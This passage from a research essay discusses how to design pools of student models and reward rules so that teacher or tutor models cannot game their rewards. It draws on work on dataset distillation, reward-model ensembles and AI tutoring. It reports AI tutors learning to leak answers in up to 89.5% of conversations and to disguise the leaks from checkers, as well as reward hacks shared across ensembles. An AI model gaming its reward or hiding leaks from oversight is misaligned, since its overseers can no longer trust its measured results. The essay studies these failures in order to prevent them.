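So a teacher can learn to teach students outside its pool. But a correlation of 0.36 is modest, and the images may still suit some architectures much better than others. Such and colleagues also didn't compare these image generators with one trained against a single architecture, so we can't tell from their results how much the variety in width contributed.

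### Why a very mixed pool can fail

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix their baseline with a "model pool". At each restart, the procedure uses the original network with probability 0.9 and a variant with probability 0.1. Each variant has the same depth and width but a random activation function, normalization layer and pooling layer, which gives 32 combinations.

The gains were small. At 10 images per class and 1,000 iterations, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 23.4% on AlexNet, from 27.4% to 29.3% on a simple multilayer network and from 22.2% to 23.8% on LeNet. VGG11 stayed at 30.4%, and ResNet18 fell from 15.6% to 14.9%. This is roughly what the formula for the expected reward predicts, because a trick that works on the main network keeps nine tenths of its value. The pool varied the normalization layer, which mattered so much for Zhao and colleagues, in only a small share of the restarts.

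Zhou and colleagues kept the variants similar and rare because very different networks stopped the procedure from converging. When they mixed four dissimilar networks in equal shares, with one image per class, accuracy fell to between 10% and 14%, close to guessing. With 10 images per class it was 16.4% on LeNet, 16.1% on AlexNet and 23.2% on VGG11. Those three networks were in the pool, and the images still taught them less than the baseline images, which the procedure had made without them. (The appendix with these results gives the preferred pool higher scores than the main experiment does, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

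If the reward stays flat with a mixed pool, the teacher's tricks for gaming it may no longer work, or the teacher may be unable to learn anything because different students push its training in incompatible directions. One way to find out which is to start with similar students and widen the pool gradually.

Later work gained much more from using dissimilar networks. In *Dataset Distillation via Committee Voting*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) shaped the images with a committee of pretrained networks, using two chosen at random at each step. They made 10 images for each of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K and trained new ResNet-18 students on them. With ResNet-18 as the only committee member, the students reached 43.1% accuracy. Adding ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 one after another raised this to 43.8%, 45.4%, 48.3% and 49.5%, even though each addition reduced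 the influence of the students' own architecture on the images.

The committee's images also helped students whose architectures were not in the committee. Compared with images from ResNet-18 alone, they added about 8 points on average both for students with the five member architectures and for students with four others. The largest gain, from 28.3% to 39.2%, came on Swin-Tiny, which is a transformer and so quite unlike the five convolutional members. If the images had only combined tricks specific to the five members, the other architectures should have gained less.

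There are two reasons for caution. Some of the improvement may come from better labels, because the committee also votes on the labels that the students learn from. And the committee members only guide how the images are made; unlike students in a reward scheme, they never learn from the images and then take a test.

The committee probably succeeded where the equal mix failed because its members had more in common. All five had already trained on the real images, and all use batch normalization, which the method relies on. The networks in the failed mix started from random weights, so an image that was useful to one was less likely to be useful to the others.

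Moser, Sarode and colleagues (2025) also mix architectures in *PRISM*, but give them different roles. One network pushes each image towards its category, while a random selection of others keeps the image's statistics natural. They argue that rotating several networks of a single architecture, as an earlier method did, leaves that architecture's bias in place. PRISM scored slightly higher than EDC, the strongest earlier method with several networks, for ResNet-18 students at 50 images per class (59.0% against 58.0%). EDC was ahead by 3 points for ResNet-101 students at 10 images per class.

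Nobody has solved the general problem of making distilled data work across architectures. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, lists larger and more varied architectures among the remaining challenges, and *DIVER* (2026) still describes images made with one simple network as overfitted to that network's architecture.

A designer can't swap the normalization layer of a pretrained language model and expect it to keep working, so varying the architecture of language-model students mostly means using different models. Zhong and Liu's method may offer a shortcut. They randomly skip layers during training, which makes a deep network behave like a collection of shallower ones, and this reduced the gap between architectures. Skipping layers might also turn one language model into students of many effective depths, but it is unclear whether this would disrupt a teacher's tricks.

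### Size and ability

Small and large students have different weaknesses. A small language model may lose points for answering in the wrong format, and a teacher can earn reward by fixing that without improving the model's mathematics. The teacher earns no reward for this with a stronger student that already formats its answers correctly, so including one should reduce the incentive to teach formatting alone.

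The drawback is that the value of an honest lesson also depends on the student's ability. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models attempt maths problems eight times each and grouped the problems by whether a model always, sometimes or never solved them. Switching to another model moved 32.3% of the problems to a different group. The kind of reinforcement learning they study uses differences between successful and failed attempts, so a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. In a pool with a very wide range of ability, many good problems will be useless to some of the students, and the reward will fall for reasons unrelated to cheating.

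Problems tailored to one model can also help another. Lu and colleagues generated problems at the right difficulty for gpt-oss-120b, and training on them raised its average on eight maths benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8. Training on the same problems raised DeepSeek v4 Flash from 72.4 to 77.9. Both models are strong, so these results don't show whether the problems would help a student a fortieth of the size. A reasonable compromise is to include students of two or three sizes that could all plausibly learn from the same lesson.

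### Pretraining data

Using students with separate pretraining should disrupt signals that only related models pick up, along with quirks that come from a particular collection of text. The evidence suggests that this helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied how misalignment passes from a teacher to a student through innocuous training data. The rate of transfer was highest when the data came from a model in the teacher's own family, but it remained substantial when the data came from another family. This may be partly because the researchers had misaligned the data generators on the same material as the teacher.

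The same teaching method can also help students from different model families. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) rewrites worked solutions to suit the student that will learn from them. On questions that require several facts, the rewritten solutions beat both plain answers and the original solutions for all four students tested, who came from the Qwen3 and Gemma4 families. However, the method's lead over other rewriting strategies varied with the student, and on a second set of questions it came first for only three of the four. In the notation used here, the method has a solid g and some h, which a comparison on one student would have mixed together.

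Models from different companies aren't independent, because their developers train on much of the same public text. A pool of five models from different families is still likely to be more varied than one of five sizes from the same family, which often share both training data and a tokenizer.

### Training recipes

The clearest evidence for any kind of variety concerns the recipe. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to act as a practice environment for game-playing agents. The main task was CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each round works like this:

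1. The procedure makes 16 slightly altered copies of the practice environment.
2. A new agent with random weights trains in each copy.
3. Each agent then plays the real game, and its score there becomes the reward.
4. The procedure shifts the practice environment towards the copies that earned more.

Ferreira and colleagues trained 40 environments with one fixed recipe for the agents. For another 40, they drew the recipe at random before each agent's training: the learning rate within a ninefold range, the batch size and network width between 42 and 384, and one to three hidden layers. They then trained 10 new agents with random recipes in each environment and tested every agent on 10 real games. The agents had fresh weights under both conditions, so the comparison shows what varied recipes add to fresh initialization. (Because width and depth were part of the draw, it isn't purely a test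 of recipes in the narrow sense.)

Environments made with a fixed recipe gave the worst results, worse than practising on the real game. Those made with varied recipes trained agents reliably and in about 60% fewer steps than the real game (6,818 against 16,887). Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to the fixed settings.

The benefit carried over to a related learning algorithm that was not used to train the environments. Agents using it again needed about half as many steps as in the real game. Transfer was poor overall with TD3, which learns in a different way. Five environments did work well with TD3, but the researchers picked them for their high TD3 scores. All the test recipes also fell within the ranges used in training, so the results don't guarantee transfer beyond those ranges. A designer should therefore make the ranges wide enough to cover every recipe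 that future users of the teacher's output might choose.

In a second set of experiments, the agents practised in the real game and the teacher adjusted only the points they received. Varying the recipe brought no improvement, and the teachers showed little overfitting. A teacher that controls less of what the student sees may have fewer ways to exploit a recipe, which would explain these results. The first set of experiments is the closer comparison for someone training a teacher that writes all the student's data. Ferreira later took another approach in *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025), training a general simulator on randomly generated data instead of on students' scores, so that it has no particular students to overfit to.

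The order of the data can also vary between students. Such and colleagues got their best results when the generator controlled the exact sequence of batches, and worse ones when they shuffled it. Some of that advantage may come from teaching things in a sensible order, and some may depend on a schedule that no other student will follow. For students that write long answers, the token limit matters too. When Lu and colleagues raised it from 16,000 to 64,000, the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. If the limit never changes, a teacher can gain reward by making students' answers shorter without improving them.

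After seeds, recipes are the easiest thing to vary. They require no additional models, and the designer can draw a new combination for every student.

### Stage of training

A teacher that meets only well-trained students can come to rely on conventions that beginners don't follow. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, studied this problem using a cooperative game in which two players cook together and have to divide the work. Agents that practise with copies of themselves, or with one another in a group, learn habits that suit those partners and then play badly with strangers.

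The remedy, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains several agents separately, each from a different random seed and with copies of itself, and saves earlier versions of each. It then trains a new agent to play well with all of them, including the saved versions. These partners differ in habits because of their seeds and in skill because they were saved at different stages of training. The new agent scored higher with unfamiliar agents and with people than agents trained by the other methods, including one trained with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner.

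The designer of a student pool faces a choice similar to the one in Fictitious Co-Play, although there both players score together and the partner doesn't have to learn anything. Some developers of open language models publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, and these would make a natural set of students at different stages. The partners in Fictitious Co-Play also come from training that didn't involve the new agent, so they had no chance to adapt to it. A pool whose students keep learning from the teacher loses that advantage.

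Later methods deliberately try to make the partners differ. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) gives the population a bonus for varied behaviour. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which looks for partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with each other. In a study with 25 people, CoMeDi's agent was the only one that scored higher with human partners than an expert human did.

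If partners are rewarded for low scores with strangers, a partner can earn the bonus by spoiling every game with a stranger. CoMeDi includes a safeguard against this self-sabotage. A student pool needs the same care, because selecting students on whom other students' lessons don't work may favour students that hardly learn from anything.

Instead of drawing partners from a finite collection, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model that generates new ones. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the game as well as the partner. The equivalent for a teacher would be to vary the subject and the test along with the students.

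### More students or more varied students

Research on emergent communication suggests that a bigger pool helps mainly when its members differ. In Li and Bowling's game, the speaker's code became slightly more regular when the number of listeners rose from one to ten. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) gave agents different learning speeds by updating some more often than others. Measures of the language's quality then rose with population size, and the benefit of ten agents over two grew as the speeds became more unequal.

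The paper traces this to pairs in which a fast-learning speaker meets a slow-learning listener. The speaker can adapt its code, and the listener is too slow to keep up with an awkward one. By analogy, a student pool may benefit from some slow learners, such as students with a low learning rate or few training steps. A teacher would earn little reward from them for a private code that takes many examples to learn. It would also earn little for a difficult but honest lesson, which is a reason to include only a few slow learners.

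Some arithmetic makes the same point about size. Let h vary from one teacher to another with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two students' h. The average over m students then has variance

σ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

which is what m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] unrelated students would give. Fifty students with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about two unrelated ones, and no number of additional students with that correlation will ever be worth more than two. Five unrelated students beat them easily.

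### Building a pool and checking it

The evidence supports roughly this procedure:

1. Describe the students that the teacher should eventually be good for, including their likely sizes and recipes. Set aside some types for the final test before choosing the pool.
2. List the tricks that seem possible and pick at least one kind of variety against each. Check that the variety reaches the component a trick would depend on, since networks of different widths can fall for the same one.
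3. Give every candidate a few lessons of known quality, and drop candidates that learn nothing from good ones.
4. Measure which candidates respond alike, and put those in one group.
5. In each round, draw a group first and then a student from it. Otherwise ten variants of one model will outweigh a single model of another family.
6. Draw the seed and recipe anew for every student, after the teacher has committed to its output.

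The fourth step can use a test from work on cooperative games. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) checks populations of eight agents by comparing how well each plays with itself and with the others. Similarly, a designer can train a small teacher on each candidate alone, then have every teacher teach every candidate. Suppose the teacher trained on student A raises A's score by 12 points, B's by 11 and C's by 4, while the one trained on C raises C's score by 10 points and A's and B's by 5 each. A and B are then nearly interchangeable and belong in one group, while C adds variety to the pool.

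Training a teacher for each candidate may take too much compute. The designer can instead collect about 30 varied sets of lessons from sources such as saved versions of the teacher, other models and differently prompted copies. The designer then measures how much each candidate gains from each set and computes how the candidates' gains correlate.

Before correlating students' gains, the designer should subtract, for each set of lessons, the average gain of some reference students outside the pool. Otherwise the correlations will be misleadingly high, because good lessons help nearly everyone. The remainder approximates h, and students whose remainders correlate strongly are likely to share quirks. Differences in average gain don't show that students respond to different lessons. Xu and colleagues found that three model families gained very different amounts from tutoring but responded to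 the same strategies.

Subtracting the pool's own average instead requires no additional students, but it removes any quirk that every member shares, which is what needs to be detected in a pool of related students. It also lowers the correlations. With m equally varied and unrelated students, the expected correlation becomes −1/(m − 1), or −0.25 for a pool of five, so a value of zero would already be a sign of similarity.

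Noise, by contrast, makes students look more different than they are. The designer can measure this effect by training the same student twice on each set of lessons, with different seeds, and correlating the two runs' results across sets. If the two runs correlate at only 0.6, another student that correlates with the first at 0.6 may be a duplicate for practical purposes. These correlations are also imprecise when there are few lesson sets. With 10 sets, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.2 to 0.86, and with 30 sets the range is still 0.17 to 0.73.

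Candidates can first be screened quickly, without any teaching, by how often their answers differ. Cui and colleagues define the diversity of their committee as the average share of examples on which two members give different answers. Candidates that almost always give the same answers, right or wrong, are probably too similar to be worth testing further. Candidates that often disagree may still be too similar, because two students can know different things and fall for the same trick.

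Planting a trick is a more direct test. The designer can optimize some lessons against one candidate and see which other candidates gain from them. This shows which tricks would still earn the teacher reward with that pool. The test covers only the tricks tried, and students that respond differently to ordinary lessons may respond alike to whatever the teacher later learns. It therefore makes sense to repeat the correlation check during training, using the teacher's latest output.

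## Combining the students' scores, and the cheats that work on all of them

When several students learn from the same lesson, the designer has to combine their gains into a single reward for the teacher. If the designer instead draws one student at random for each lesson, the teacher's expected reward is the pool's average gain. Training every student on every lesson takes more compute, but it lets the designer use rules that depend on how the gains differ.

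### Four rules for combining gains

The usual candidates are these:

- The mean is the sum of the gains divided by the number of students.
- The median is the middle gain when the gains stand in order.
- The minimum is the smallest gain.
- Mean minus spread is the mean less k times the standard deviation, which measures how far the gains typically lie from their mean. The designer chooses k.

Suppose three teachers each teach the same five students. Teacher A teaches honestly, Teacher B has found a trick that works on the first student, and Teacher C leaks the test. The last column uses k = 1.

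| Teacher | Gains in points | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 4, 5, 3, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| B, keyed to one student | 16, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 4.6 | 2 | 1 | −1.1 |
| C, leaks the test | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12.0 | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |

Under the mean, B ranks above A because 16 points from one student make up for poor lessons to the other four. A ranks above B under the other rules, and C ranks first under every rule.

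If the teacher's reward is the mean of five students' scores, a trick that works on only one of them keeps a fifth of its value, so it is still worth using if it takes up little of the lesson. If the reward is the median, that trick adds almost nothing, but one that works on three of the five keeps nearly all of its value. The median also lets a teacher neglect a minority of students, since gains of 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0 give the same reward as a gain of 5 for everyone.

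When the reward is the students' minimum score, the teacher gets full reward only for what works on every student. But one student can then determine the whole reward. If that student can't learn from this kind of lesson, the reward stays near zero whatever the teacher does, so the teacher can't learn from it. Noise in the scores makes this worse, because the lowest of five noisy scores is usually low partly by chance.

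Mean minus spread penalizes any difference between students' gains, including differences that honest teaching produces. Say all five students gain 4 points, for a score of 4. A better lesson raises one student's gain to 9 and leaves the rest at 4. The mean rises to 5, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 2, and the score falls to 3. The teacher would get a higher reward by teaching that student less. Under the other three rules, raising a student's gain never lowers the reward.

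The minimum and the spread also require the students' gains to be comparable. A student that always gains little will set the minimum every time. Macina and colleagues divide each gain by the room for improvement, so a student that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, having covered half the distance to 100%. This helps when students start at different levels, but not when some learn more slowly. For slower learners, the designer can divide each gain by the student's typical gain on lessons of known quality.

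It is no accident that C wins under every rule. In the notation used earlier, student s gains g + c + h(s), and only h(s) differs between students. If every gain rises by the same amount, the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus spread all rise by that amount too. So each rule gives

reward = g + c + (the rule applied to the h values)

and the choice of rule affects only the last term. A leak worth 12 points to everyone will beat an honest lesson worth 11 points to everyone, and no cleverer average will change that.

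### Why fifty students may be little better than five

The same reasoning limits what extra students can do. Treat h as the error in one student's gain as a measure of teaching value, with variance σ² and correlation ρ between students, as in the previous section. Each error then splits into a part that all the students share, with variance ρσ², and a part of the student's own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over n students leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the rest by n:

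variance of the mean = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average score is 0.60σ² for five students and 0.51σ² for fifty, and adding more students can't reduce it below 0.50σ². If the scores were uncorrelated, the variance would be 0.20σ² for five students and 0.02σ² for fifty.

Going from five students to fifty therefore takes ten times as many training runs and removes only 15% of the remaining variance. Keeping five students but lowering their correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the variance by 40%, to 0.36σ². Switching to another rule, such as the median or the minimum, doesn't remove the limit, because the shared part shifts every student's gain by the same amount and so shifts the combined score by that amount too.

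The same limit applies to panels of models that vote on an answer. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that under uniform correlation, the panel's error rate approaches a fixed level, which may be above zero, as models are added. The problem is most severe when the panel is one model sampled repeatedly. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among answers from the same model. Training a tutor against 16 samples from one frozen student is therefore much closer to training it against one student than against 16.

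### What reward-model ensembles achieved

The closest case with good measurements is training chatbots on human preferences. A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and the chatbot then trains to score well on those predictions. If it trains long enough, it learns to exploit errors in the reward model, and its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. An ensemble combines several reward models, much as a pool combines several students.

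In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, which gave them a true score for every answer. They trained five much smaller reward models on the large model's choices, and in some experiments they flipped a quarter of those choices at random, because human judges often disagree. The five learned from the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and the order of the examples.

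In the simpler test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the ensemble picked one. Ensembles improved the true score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, taking the mean score eventually led to worse picks as the number of candidates grew. Using the minimum score, or a version of the mean minus the spread, avoided this.

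Reinforcement learning put more optimization pressure on the ensembles. The two cautious rules reduced the exploitation but didn't end it, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original language model prevented the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance. Ensembles of four and five members worked about equally well, and both beat ensembles of three.

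Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five members disagreed. With wrong labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20% when the rule penalized disagreement. A designer who rewards the mean should therefore still log the variance, because a steady climb may mean the teacher is finding tricks that work on only some students.

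Coste and colleagues' penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is in squared points, so a change of units can change which teacher scores higher. With half the variance subtracted, Teacher A scores 3.8 and Teacher B scores −11.7, as intended. If the designer records the same gains as fractions (0.04 instead of 4), the penalty becomes a hundred times weaker relative to the mean, and B scores 0.044 to A's 0.040. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids the problem.

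Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic, for reasons that matter more for student pools. They used real human preferences and varied the reward models more deeply. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They grouped these into ensembles of five, whose members either had different pretraining seeds or shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

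The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but they often disagreed about which answer was best when someone searched for high-scoring ones. Given 64 candidate summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest models gave the same summary the highest score 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't.

The table gives the results for the largest models on this task. Each figure is the percentage of posts for which a bigger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model.

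| Rule | Different pretraining seeds | Different fine-tuning seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| Median | 88.9 | 86.7 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 86.8 |

A single reward model scored 85.3% on average. How the ensemble members differed mattered more than how their scores were combined. The plain mean did best, except with the smallest models, where the cautious rules did slightly better. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining seeds did clearly better with medium-sized reward models (a final score of 2.04, against 1.56 for fine-tuning seeds and 1.43 for a single model), but the two kinds of ensemble tied at about 2.4 with the largest ones.

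The mean looks worse in the worked example than in these results, probably because 64 ordinary summaries seldom include anything as lopsided as Teacher B's lesson. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, searched through thousands of candidates with a noisier reward, and a teacher that trains for hundreds of rounds also searches extensively. A reasonable plan is to start with the mean, since it discards the least information, and move to the median or a mild spread penalty if the logged spread keeps growing.

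### The errors every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues went on to look for reward hacking that even their most varied ensembles failed to stop, and they found five examples:

- Chatbots trained for helpfulness began to answer in lists. About half of the answers took this form by the end, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human data, whether people had preferred them or not.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
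- The longest passage that those summaries copied from the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- The accurate summaries also stopped mentioning numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

The ensemble encouraged each habit about as strongly as its members did. Each member had learned a weak association, such as one between longer summaries and better ones, and extended it far beyond anything in its training data. They all extended it in the same direction, so there was no disagreement for a rule to detect. Ensembles helped least on the factual accuracy task, where any model could easily score well by giving short answers.

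The comparison with students isn't exact, because a student's score depends on whether its answers are right, while a reward model's score is only a prediction of someone's opinion. A pool of students should therefore share fewer errors of this kind. But the students all take the same test, and a lesson that exploits a flaw in it can raise all their scores.

Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single network with three output heads gave about as much protection as three separate reward models. A student pool could likewise use one shared model with several small trainable parts, but those parts would share any flaws the model acquired in pretraining. The pool would lose the variety in pretraining that helped Eisenstein and colleagues. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward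 Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training against every reward function that correlates well enough with the true one, rather than against a handful of examples. A teacher could similarly be prepared for the worst plausible student, although it is unclear how to list the plausible students.

### Different language models, the same mistakes

Language models from different companies aren't independent students, as the previous section noted, and recent measurements show how alike their mistakes are.

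*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Having the same developer or the same base architecture each added about 7 points to the agreement on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies and architectures. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A designer who picks students by company or model name could therefore end up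 with the same model twice.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more careful measure. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

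On the similarity measure, independent models score 0 and identical, fully confident ones score 1. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose from the weakest group to the strongest. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a quite different architecture may not be enough to avoid the trend.

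Figures from panels of AI judges fit the formula above. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, no lower than the 0.40 among several versions of Google's Gemini. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.88 independent votes to 3.83. This is another reason to include students of different ability, although the larger panel didn't always vote more accurately.

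A majority vote doesn't help when most of the voters make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Taking the median of the students' scores has the same weakness.

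All these studies compare wrong answers, and agreement on those only roughly predicts whether the same trick will work on two students. Until someone measures the correlation of h directly, 0.4 is a sensible starting guess for students from different companies. At that correlation, five students are equivalent to about 1.9 uncorrelated ones.

### Does variety select for tricks that work on everyone?

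An obvious objection to this approach is that if the designer punishes every trick that works on only some students, the teacher will get better and better at the tricks that work on all of them. The usual reply is that such tricks are fewer and easier to see.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a teacher searches through many possible lessons. Their teaching value varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, each student's error varies by the same amount, and the errors correlate at 0.5. The teacher rewards itself by the mean and settles on a lesson that scores two standard deviations above average. If everything follows a bell curve, each source of variation contributes to the winning score in proportion to its variance:

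| Students in the pool | Score above average | From real teaching | From tricks the pool shares | From tricks on single students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 25.3 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 24.6 | 16.3 | 8.1 | 0.2 |

Going from one student to fifty cuts the total points from tricks from 14.1 to 8.3. The contribution from shared tricks rises from 7.1 to 8.1, so the objection is correct on that point, but real teaching grows in the same proportion. In this model variety is clearly worth having, and the first five students provide most of its benefit.

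Bell curves describe an accumulation of small quirks better than they describe a single large cheat, such as leaking answers. A teacher that finds a large cheat will use it whether it has one student or fifty. The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained without a penalty learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, and it had only one student, so variety in the pool didn't cause this. The bell-curve model does leave out one possible effect of variety. When a trick that works on one student no longer earns enough reward, a teacher that would otherwise have stopped there might keep searching until it finds one that works on all of them. An experiment that counted both kinds of trick with and without a varied pool would show how often this happens.

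Any trick that works on five students also works on each of them, so shared tricks can't outnumber the tricks that work on any one student. How many fewer there are depends on how correlated the students' errors are. The nine judges all got the same 51 questions wrong, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such question. Multiplying probabilities as if students erred independently (one student in ten falls for a trick, so one pool of five in 100,000 does) will therefore badly underestimate the number of shared tricks.

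Shared tricks are probably easier to see. A trick that works on students with different weights, tokenizers and training recipes can't depend on those details, so it has to work through something the students have in common. That is mostly the meaning of the text and the content of the test, and people can read both. The five habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found fit this description, because counting lists, characters and digits was enough to reveal them. But this evidence is biased, because it leaves out any shared tricks that went unnoticed.

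Shared tricks are also harder to detect from the scores. A trick that works on a single student makes the gains differ between students, which a program can watch for. Teacher C's gains are the same for every student, so an alarm based on disagreement doesn't go off even as the reward reaches a record high. Varying the students replaces cheats that a program could detect from the scores with cheats that somebody has to look for in the output. This is worthwhile only if the designer then looks, and the rest of this section explains how.

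### Tests the teacher cannot prepare for

A teacher can leak a test only if it knows the questions. The designer should therefore hide them from the teacher, as SOAR does, and avoid public benchmarks, which a teacher that is a language model may remember from pretraining.

Testing students on problems other than the exact ones they were taught also helps. Macina and colleagues built 8,671 problem pairs for their test, each matching an original problem with an unseen variant that has different numbers or a different story but the same solution method. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants, then solved each one without seeing its earlier answer. The researchers kept a variant only if the two answers matched and it wasn't much harder or easier than the original. They measured how often the student could solve each variant unaided before tutoring began, so the tutor couldn't lower that baseline.

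Training without the variants, which tested students on the tutored problem itself, raised the share of conversations in which the tutor handed over the solution from 31% to 47%. The measured gain hardly changed (0.25 with the variants in training and 0.23 without, on the same final test). The gain also differed little between tutors. Two models that handed over the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while competent tutors ranged from 0.19 to 0.29, even though the test hid everything the tutor had written. A student that copies a worked solution into its own notes can apply the same method to the variant, so a leak remains useful even when the leaked answer is useless.

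For teachers that write training data, the equivalent precaution is a second test that never affects the reward. If Teacher A's students gain 4 points on the rewarded test and 3.5 on the second, they have probably learned something. If Teacher C's students gain 12 points on the rewarded test and none on the second, they have learned only the rewarded test. The designer should look at the second test rarely, because repeatedly using its results to choose between teachers turns it into another reward.

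The second test must also come from a different source than the first. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their chatbots with a large reward model trained on the same human preference data as the ensemble, and then with a separate language model that had not been trained on that data. The separate model revealed more reward hacking. Its ratings of the outputs were falling at a stage when the reward model's ratings were still rising. Likewise, if both tests are multiple-choice, a lesson in how to guess at multiple-choice questions will look like real progress on both, so one of them should require full answers.

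A narrow test can make teaching hard to distinguish from leaking. If every test question is about quadratic equations, a teacher that writes only quadratic equations is teaching to the test without having seen it. Whether this counts as a shared exploit depends on what the designer wanted students to learn, and the remedy is a test as broad as that goal.

### Checking for leaked answers

Because a teacher may go on leaking answers even when it no longer pays, some schemes also check the teacher's output directly.

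Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a language model as the checker. It read each finished conversation with two sets of instructions, one asking whether the tutor had leaked the answer and the other whether the tutor had been helpful, and it gave two verdicts on each. If any of the four verdicts was negative, the tutor lost λ points:

reward = student's solve rate − λ (if any verdict is negative)

The solve rate runs from 0 to 1. The table shows what happened to tutors trained with different penalties.

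| Penalty λ | Student's gain in points | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The strongest penalty cut leaks from 89.5% to 5.4% and the gain from 36.2 points to 21.2. Some of the lost 15 points were never real teaching, so the real loss in teaching is smaller. The tutor still taught almost twice as effectively as before training and leaked far less. Results changed unevenly between the weaker penalties, which suggests that they vary a good deal from run to run. A harsher version replaced the whole reward with a fixed penalty after any negative verdict. It led to about as few leaks (5.3%) but reduced the gain to 12.6 points, barely above the untrained tutor's.

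A penalty deters leaks only if the penalty times the detection rate exceeds what a leak adds to the reward. Suppose a student solves a problem 30% of the time after honest tutoring and always after a leak, so that leaking adds 0.7 to the reward. A penalty of 0.5 is then too small even if the checker catches every leak, and a penalty of 1 is enough only if the checker catches more than 70% of them. If the teacher learns to disguise its leaks, the detection rate falls, and a penalty that used to be large enough may no longer deter them.

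Tutors with low penalties did sometimes disguise a leak by giving away the last step as a question, such as "2+3=?". *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors treat students fairly, counts cases like this as leaks. For the problem 2 × 12, a tutor that writes "20 + 4" has leaked. Macina and colleagues also count it as a leak when the tutor leaves the student only a trivial step. Blocking only the final answer is also defensible. Xu and colleagues do this so that the teacher can still demonstrate intermediate steps.

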